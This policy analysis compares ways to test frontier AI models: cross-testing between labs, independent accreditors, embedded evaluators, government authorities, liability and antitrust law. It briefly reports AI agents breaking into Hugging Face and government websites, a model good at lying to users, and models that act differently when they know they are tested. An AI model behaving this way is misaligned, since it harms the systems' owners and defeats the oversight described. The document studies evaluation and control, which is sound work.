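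The labs need to agree on the limit together, but they don't need a jointly owned organisation to take the measurement. The calculation takes little effort, because the model only has to read a text and nobody has to coax it into performing. The labs would need a common unit and a common text that none of them had trained on. They would also need somebody with access to each model during training, since a review in the last 30 days before release would come too late to enforce a limit on development. An embedded evaluator, with permanent access inside the lab, could do this, and so could a government institute.

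Perplexity alone would not be enough, though. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through training after the stage that perplexity measures, so a limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure leaves out gains from reasoning, and he wants the limits to use "other measurements" too. If those include dangerous-capability tests, the checker needs the skill and computing power to run them, which strengthens the case for a shared tester. The milestone would be even harder to check, since experts would have to judge whether a new monitoring method works.

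### Cross-testing instead of a joint body

The labs could also test one another's models, as Musk suggested in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk wanted competitors to have a week or two of early access to each new model, and the government to act only if a company failed to deal with a flagged problem.

In September Musk was more specific, telling the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that each company's safety tests should be run on every other company's models, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and wanted three or four Chinese companies to join them. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he accepted this might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. He said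 the other labs had not agreed.

His design would have many of the benefits expected of a joint body. Each company's tests would run on every model, so the models could be compared on the same set of tests. Each test would be new to every lab except the one that wrote it, at least the first time it was used. The testers and computers already exist. Rivals would also have a reason to look hard for faults, although they might exaggerate them to delay a competitor's launch, or go easy on one another.

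The main difficulty is access. If eight companies tested one another's models, there would be 56 pairings of tester and developer, and in each one a company would hand its newest product to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had tried a limited exchange in 2025, discussed a much more cautious arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026, and 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarised the terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would get access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary software interface, and neither would keep the other's data. The agreement excluded unreleased models, so any dangerous ability the tests found would already be available to customers.

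Accounts differ on what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as ongoing, as did Fladgate in late October. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, claims the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage.

A shared body could avoid the access problem by itself running each lab's tests on the others' models. The labs would not have to show competitors their unreleased models, and the body could keep each set of tests from the lab whose model it was testing. An independent evaluator or a government institute could do the same if the labs trusted it with the models and the tests.

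## The case for leaving the tests to independent evaluators or government

Many people who want outsiders to test frontier models would rather the labs did not own the tester. Some would let industry pay for shared equipment but have independent organisations set the standards and run the tests. Others think a public authority should be responsible for testing, because only a government can make a company hand over a model or keep it off the market. These positions overlap, since a government can also license private testers and order companies to give them access.

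### Dividing the work by who pays for it

The most complete plan for independent testing appeared nine days after Hassabis's. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations with Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy. They accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice, but their concern is how to divide its work and money.

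Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would split the work into three functions, with separate structures and funding from the start. The first is writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for these. Industry money would go into the second, infrastructure, meaning the shared testing tools that every evaluator uses, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the third, the evaluations. The three suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The two organisations would coordinate existing evaluators in governments, non-profits and universities.

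The labs would therefore lose two of the jobs that Hassabis's body would do with their funding: writing the standards and running the tests. The plan is less detailed about who decides whether a model may go on sale.

The standards need the closest guarding because a company with influence over them can weaken the requirements for every model at once, without altering any test results. Paying for testing tools gives a company fewer opportunities for influence, but still some. If the shared software had too small a default computing budget, or tools that suited some models better than others, every evaluator who accepted the defaults would get scores that were too low in the same way. Independent evaluators would need the freedom to change the tools, and engineers good enough to know when to do it.

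Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also propose agreements in which a lab commits several years of both funding and access to its models, including unreleased internal ones, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. At present a company decides whether to admit outside testers, usually for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. If funding and access were arranged separately, a lab that disliked a report could stop sharing models but keep paying, and might still appear to support independent testing. A joint commitment would at least make the withdrawal visible. However, labs would then be committing money to the organisations that examine them as well as to the tools, so only the standards would be fully insulated from industry money.

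The plan sorts findings into three levels of secrecy. The public would see unclassified ratings, the lab would receive confidential findings, and officials with security clearance would see classified details of what the model can do. If testers found that a model can help a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen, they could publish the rating and show the lab which requests its safeguards should have stopped, while the details of the step stayed classified. The plan calls for these levels from the first day because governments tend to classify more and more when no limits have been set. A small group with security clearance in the intelligence agencies would share what it knows about real threats, so that testers could design better tests without the government writing them.

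The body would certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than certify a model based on one test on one date. A certificate based on the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested, for instance, would soon have been out of date, because a later version did much better. But tests would still be needed. A company can follow a good procedure and still fail to bring out its model's full capabilities, and someone has to run the model to find that out.

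Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy concede that nobody, public or private, has yet done frontier evaluation at scale. They would have the labs lend engineers to build the shared tools while a profession of evaluators develops. They would support that profession with stable careers, scholarships in exchange for service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from using the job as a stepping stone to the labs. This would take years, and they ask the body to say openly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence.

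### Accrediting the tester instead of testing the model

Accreditation is a way to use many evaluators without trusting all of them blindly. The accrediting organisation sets standards for competence and independence and examines applicants against them. It might, for example, ask an applicant to test a model whose abilities the organisation already knows. It authorises those that pass, inspects their work from time to time, and withdraws the authorisation if the work is poor. It never has to handle an unreleased model, so it needs far less computing power and is a less attractive target for spies than an organisation that runs the tests itself.

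According to reports from September, SAFA would set qualifications for outside auditors, which is part of what independent testing requires. Anthropic has published its own criteria for a qualified evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four: expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has failed because the model only pretended to behave well; financial and operational independence from the company; enough access to see how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work; and freedom to publish. An accreditor could check the first two before testing began, but the other two depend on what the developer allows, so a qualified evaluator could still learn very little.

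Accreditation also applies to an organisation rather than to each of its results, so accredited teams will still differ in how well they elicit a model's capabilities. If developers can choose among them, the less skilful teams could win more work because they are less likely to find dangerous capabilities. A similar incentive has caused problems in credit ratings.

Legislators in California have proposed two accreditation schemes of their own, neither of which would have the state run the tests. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from the same session, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It covers AI auditors in general, not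 only those who examine frontier models.

The legal protection in SB 813 would give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme. It would also make a carelessly issued certificate more harmful, because people the model injured would find it harder to win compensation. Amodei says in his essay of 30 November that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

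Other state laws concentrate on disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act together as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported. He says such laws aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Disclosure gives outside evaluators something to check, but it does not by itself let them examine the model.

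### Evaluators inside the labs

A tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before release sees only the end of its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, gives other reasons for starting earlier. A model may do damage while its developer is using it internally, long before its public release. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

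These arguments count against any tester that works only in the last weeks before release, whether a lab, a government or an industry body pays for it. Hassabis's 30-day review would miss the same things.

Amodei's answer in September was to commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with continuing access like that of employees. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Altman replied that it was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

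Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR had received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae adds that Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified.

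METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. The restriction may exist because a detailed report on the information a model can give about pathogens could help an attacker. But it also lets Anthropic hold back an unwelcome finding in one of the main fields of dangerous-capability testing. The Council on Foreign Relations plan would address the same danger without requiring the company's consent, by publishing a rating and keeping the details secret.

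OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside organisations (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months finding out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls placed on them or on their successors. The team will look at whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

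ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what the others will do. METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish its findings.

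Most of this work concerns what models are inclined to do and whether OpenAI would notice, not how well models could attack a network or help make a weapon. Embedded evaluators therefore do not replace a team that runs secret cyber or biology tests. But they can check things that team cannot see from outside, such as whether the lab trained on the test questions, whether it submitted a weaker version of the model, and whether its own engineers got higher scores from the model than it reported.

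### An auditor for every signatory

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence could extend outside scrutiny to more companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it in autumn 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

CNA reports that the government and the signatories agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the same day they are to announce a process for controls that check models' alignment and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

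The published milestones let the company choose its auditor. They set no qualifications for auditors and do not require them to test for dangerous capabilities or publish anything. An auditor that checked only whether the company had followed its own rules could apparently satisfy the milestones. SAFA's qualifications for auditors were likely to come only after the companies had appointed their first auditors.

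The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration from November, also commits companies to allow some independent testing. Ten companies agreed to it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how to enforce the declaration.

### What evaluators can see depends on the developer

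All of these arrangements depend on the labs' permission. METR used to have even less to rely on. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had tried out informal testing procedures with OpenAI, Anthropic and others but had no formal agreements guaranteeing access. It also says that to judge GPT-4's risky abilities reliably, METR would need to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning, additional training that can bring out hidden skills.

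OpenAI's new programme shows how much a company can restrict evaluators even after letting them in. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

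OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell whether a clean report covers everything or only the few things Apollo could examine.

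The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Six people who must both read a lab's internal documents and design their own tests will leave much of the lab unexamined.

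Still, some evaluators that rely on a company's permission have criticized its work. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development and said that this part did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers from such surveys. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

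METR says that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it access and tokens for its work. Anthropic's good reaction to criticism is encouraging, but it doesn't show how other companies would react, or how Anthropic would react if a finding threatened an important launch. An evaluator's financial independence is also easier to protect than other kinds, because a foundation can replace a lab's funding, but the evaluator still needs the lab to provide its unreleased model.

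### A public authority with power over release

Only law can require a company to give testers access to its models. Only law can stop a company from releasing a model that has failed its tests, unless the company has agreed not to release it. An industry body could hold both powers, but government would have to grant them. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only US federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. People who favour a public tester ask why a government that makes testing compulsory should give the job to a body funded by the companies being tested.

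Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aeroplanes, cars and drugs, and bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's release.

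Amodei's proposal would allow either a federal agency or private organisations to run the tests. The government would authorise and inspect any private testers, an approach he calls "regulatory markets", and would keep the final decision. His position is therefore compatible with much of the Council on Foreign Relations plan, except on who makes that decision.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's accompanying framework, would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer can count these operations before training ends, whereas Hassabis's body would have to run benchmarks to find out which models it covered. However, the computing threshold would miss a dangerous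 model trained with fewer operations.

Penalties would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. But outside testers would do less under the summary's proposal than under the essay's. Each developer would test its own models, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of those tests and the developer's risk reports. Reviewing a developer's tests takes much less work than repeating them, and a reviewer who never runs the model may not discover that the developer elicited its capabilities poorly.

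By 30 November Amodei wanted government involved earlier. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under his new outline, state agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and risk assessment would extend to the training and internal use of models. The government could block a model's training as well as its release if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

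Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, which is much shorter than its chief executive thinks the law should require. He writes in the essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic's support for regulation also has critics. When the June essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a different complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Calvin's view is that the draft would override significant parts of state law while setting an enormously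 high bar for the federal government to block a model. The government could then have the legal power to block models but almost never be able to use it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, took a position between Hassabis's and Amodei's. He told reporters in July that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. Kahn reports that Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards. Hassabis had said that government could make reviews compulsory once the procedure had proved itself, but he gave no date or test of success, so companies could keep saying the procedure needed more time.

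### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November that it would make some of these duties law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan. Frontier companies that want to operate in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, manage serious risks, maintain security controls, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. On the same day, the government published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website.

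The plan would compel companies to give access, but the government would not necessarily run the tests. It had no draft legislation, starting date or definition of a frontier company, and the government had not said what an independent evaluation would involve or how it would protect trade secrets. A parliamentary committee had also suggested limiting how regulators may use information that a company volunteers about unauthorised activity, which would partly address the worry that companies hide problems from anyone who can punish them. The government's announcement did not mention this idea, though it accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar protections for incident reports.

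A national law also has limited reach. Australia can set conditions for selling models to Australians, but a company that found them too demanding could leave the country out of a launch. A threat to do the same would carry far less weight in the United States, where most of the companies are based, but Congress had passed no comparable law. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the November midterms and public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

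### Government's shortage of testers and exposure to politics

CAISI is the obvious American candidate for public tester, but its recent history is the strongest argument against relying on a public tester. The Trump administration replaced its first choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. Kahn adds that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI.

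As the Burns episode suggests, a public tester must keep its distance from the companies, but much of the knowledge of how to test frontier models is inside them, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe. More money would not solve this problem. Disqualifying candidates who have worked for a lab would exclude many of the people best able to do the job, but hiring them may lead rival companies to suspect favouritism. Rules on shareholdings and waiting periods would be less wasteful than a ban on former employees, provided everyone could trust the administration to apply them evenly.

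Political pressure can also affect release decisions. The export controls that briefly took two Anthropic models off the market in June showed how quickly an official can act on a disputed finding. Anthropic's framework therefore limits the power to block releases to four catastrophic risks and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Kahn, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, preferred Hassabis's self-regulatory body to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

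Britain's AISI shows that a government can employ good testers when it pays for them. But the institute cannot require companies to give it access to their models, so when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, it could not use its staff and test ranges to assess the model before customers had it.

Licensed private testers would ease the shortage of government staff, and a law could give them the access they now have to negotiate. The government would still have to inspect their work and decide what to do when two testers disagreed about the same model. That would take fewer people than testing every release, but those people would need much the same skills and would face the same political pressure over whether a model may go on sale.

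## The case against a joint body

All the proposals so far ask developers to accept a common scheme, though they differ over who should run the tests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks each company should answer for its own models instead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, fears that rivals who write safety rules together will write them to suit themselves. A more independent board or stricter secrecy would not fully satisfy either of them.

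### Each developer answering for its own models

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Zuckerberg wrote on X that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can do so on its own, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He added that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). His example was Meta's agent, Muse, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar argument that day, saying that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, and that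 otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

Zuckerberg supports outside testing. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asking for more of them, and more kinds. In August he had said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for its model releases and review whether the releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta would therefore have its own standards, tests and reviewers, but so would every other company, and it would be hard to tell whether "safe" meant the same thing at Meta as at Google.

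Zuckerberg also thinks that holding models back can be dangerous in itself. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that he worries more about a few labs or people controlling such capable systems, and that he criticised labs for training advanced models without releasing them. On this view, a joint body that delays releases would worsen this concentration of control, because the lab could keep using the model internally while everyone else waited. The effect would be small for a 30-day review but could be large if the body refused release indefinitely.

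Critics reply that failures occurred even though these incentives already existed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Two labs that held back

Zuckerberg's argument gained some support on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it made without a joint body having to intervene. Fladgate reports that OpenAI's own tests had found the model good at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance the model's persistence in finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

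But the market incentive is strongest for preventing deception, because a model that lies to its users is a problem for the people who pay for it. A customer may be pleased with a model that helps them break into somebody else's network, so the decision is weak evidence of how a lab will treat dangerous capabilities. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber, relying on its own judgement that the safeguards were good enough. The safeguards may well be good enough, but customers had no commercial reason to insist that they were.

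OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might have. It still released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it pitched as close to Astra's quality at a much lower price, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. And OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that month, after disclosing that its agents had got into government websites. It might have made the same decision without that scrutiny, but we can't tell from one case.

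Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed a new model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. According to The Business Times, he called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Delaying pretraining can also reduce the risks of training and internal use.

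In the essay where he cited the delay, Amodei also asked for the government to have the power to halt development, and he did not offer the delay as proof that companies can be left to themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that the company sometimes does so and sometimes doesn't.

A delay hurts a lab more when its rivals keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among AI developers that progress may have to slow but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. In 2023, an open letter asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months, and none did (Felstead,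 *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). The autumn delays show that a lab will sometimes delay by weeks on its own, but they are weak evidence that it would delay by a year.

### What liability law would have to do

Zuckerberg's argument depends heavily on liability, because customers have little reason to punish a company for harm to strangers. Suppose a lab expects to earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model three months early, and the early release carries a 1% chance of a cyberattack that costs outsiders $200 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the lab ought to wait. But if it can pay out at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill is only $500 million. If victims would win in court half the time, the expected bill falls to $250 million, and the lab profits from a release that leaves outsiders worse off.

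The argument holds only if people who never used the model can sue its developer and win. That would often be hard, since the developer could blame the attacker, or a customer who had removed the safeguards. Investigators would need records good enough to trace the attack to a particular model. Developers would also need insurance or money set aside for damage larger than their own assets. And the law would have to cover harm done during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

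If the law makes a developer pay only when it was negligent, courts also have to decide what testing a reasonable developer would have done, and they would naturally look to a common standard. A law that made developers pay however careful they had been would avoid this question, but a bankrupt developer still couldn't pay in full. Individual responsibility may therefore work better if somebody writes common standards, though it need not be the labs.

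A joint tester could also weaken each lab's responsibility for its own models. A developer facing a lawsuit would point out that an expert body had examined the model and passed it. A company that had followed a written standard could make a similar defence, but a weaker one, because it would still have to show that it had run the tests properly. Legislators could reduce the problem by saying that a pass is no defence, but lab staff might still become less careful once the body had approved the model.

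### Rivals deciding who may compete

Gomez accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post of 13 September, quoted by The Straits Times, he said that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them". Two days later he told an investment summit in Toronto that the answers should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Cohere later joined the Paris call, which commits it to some independent testing, so it objects more to who makes the rules than to the rules themselves.

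Gomez also has commercial reasons for this view. In June, Gomez (2026) warned in *Fortune* that countries depend dangerously on a handful of big technology companies, a message that helps a smaller company competing with them. But the founders of the planned body have commercial interests too, and they would write the rules.

An industry body could let established AI companies shut out smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that if makers of new drugs designed the approval process for generics, they could make it so expensive that no generics reached the market. The article is about government regulation that Anthropic supports, but the analogy fits an industry body better, because the established companies would design the process themselves. Even fair tests could put small companies at a disadvantage. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01%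 of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. A voluntary scheme can have the same effect once large customers or insurers refuse to deal with models that haven't passed.

李 reports a worry that SAFA could become a new barrier to entry and that developers of open models would find it hard to take part in writing its standards. Even a neutral standard could put these developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI can sell a model with Critical cyber abilities because it controls the safeguards around the model. Once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. A rule that allows dangerous models only with reliable safeguards would therefore keep an open model off the market while allowing a closed one with the same abilities. The rule would reflect a real difference in danger,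 but it would also spare the body's founders some competition from free models.

Running the tests would also give the body control over timing. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He was attacking the idea of a government agency, but an industry body could have the same bottleneck if it ran tests rather than only writing standards. If developers submitted one model a week and each review took the full 30 days, the body would need to run four or five reviews at once to keep up. When it fell behind, it would have to decide whose model went first, and a few weeks can matter a great deal to a company about to launch.

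### What American competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a classic example.

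Companies that write a technical standard together normally get the more lenient treatment. The federal Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying standards bodies, including when they check products against their own standards. It also lets those bodies limit their liability to ordinary rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, so SAFA's founders could face triple damages even if SAFA itself did not.

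Refusing a certificate is riskier, especially if it cuts a company off from something it needs. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that a gas industry association, influenced by its competitors, had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The closest parallel in AI would be if a developer failed a test and cloud companies then agreed not to rent it computing power. Google, one of SAFA's founders, is a large cloud provider. A low rating that each customer can weigh for itself is much easier to defend.

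Companies can also break the law by using a standards vote to shut out a rival, even in an organisation that does no testing. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited some 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding that the leading steel pipe maker was liable.

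The greatest legal risk comes from agreeing to delay. Felstead examines a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a dangerous-capability test and the other developers pause work on similar models. If the labs promise one another to stop, a court may treat the promise as an unlawful limit on output, whereas there is no agreement to challenge if each lab decides alone. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but even then one company's failed test keeps another company's product off the market. Firm commitments and penalties for cheating would help make such a pause work, but they are also evidence that an agreement exists.

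Labs may not be able to defend the delay by saying that it protects the public. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more forgiving where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, with triple damages if the lab lost.

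SAFA could therefore publish methods, run tests and give each developer its results at fairly low legal risk. A rule barring members from releasing a model that fails would carry much more legal risk, unless a statute required the rule.

### Whether the labs need a waiver

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said he saw no need for one just so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two may disagree less than it seems. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while Lehane was talking about safety discussions in general. The law treats shared safety methods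 far more leniently than agreed limits on output, so both can be right.

Antitrust experts quoted by The Indian Express said existing doctrine already allows coordination to prevent catastrophic risks. Several cited an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. That statement is good support for exchanging warnings about a dangerous flaw, but much weaker support for agreeing to postpone a product.

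Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. He also thought the industry had healthy competition that could be lost. In August he had cited near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). By October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue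 a coordinated slowdown.

Mowshowitz reads the White House accord that six companies signed in the autumn as permission for the labs to meet and agree on safety standards. This makes a federal case against SAFA's standards less likely, but state attorneys general and private companies could still sue. Felstead notes that federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general. He suggests that the federal agencies issue guidance on safety cooperation, but thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. SAFA probably needs no waiver to write standards or run tests, but its members would need firmer protection to enforce shared limits on development, such as those Pachocki proposed.

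### Open membership, exemptions and published criteria

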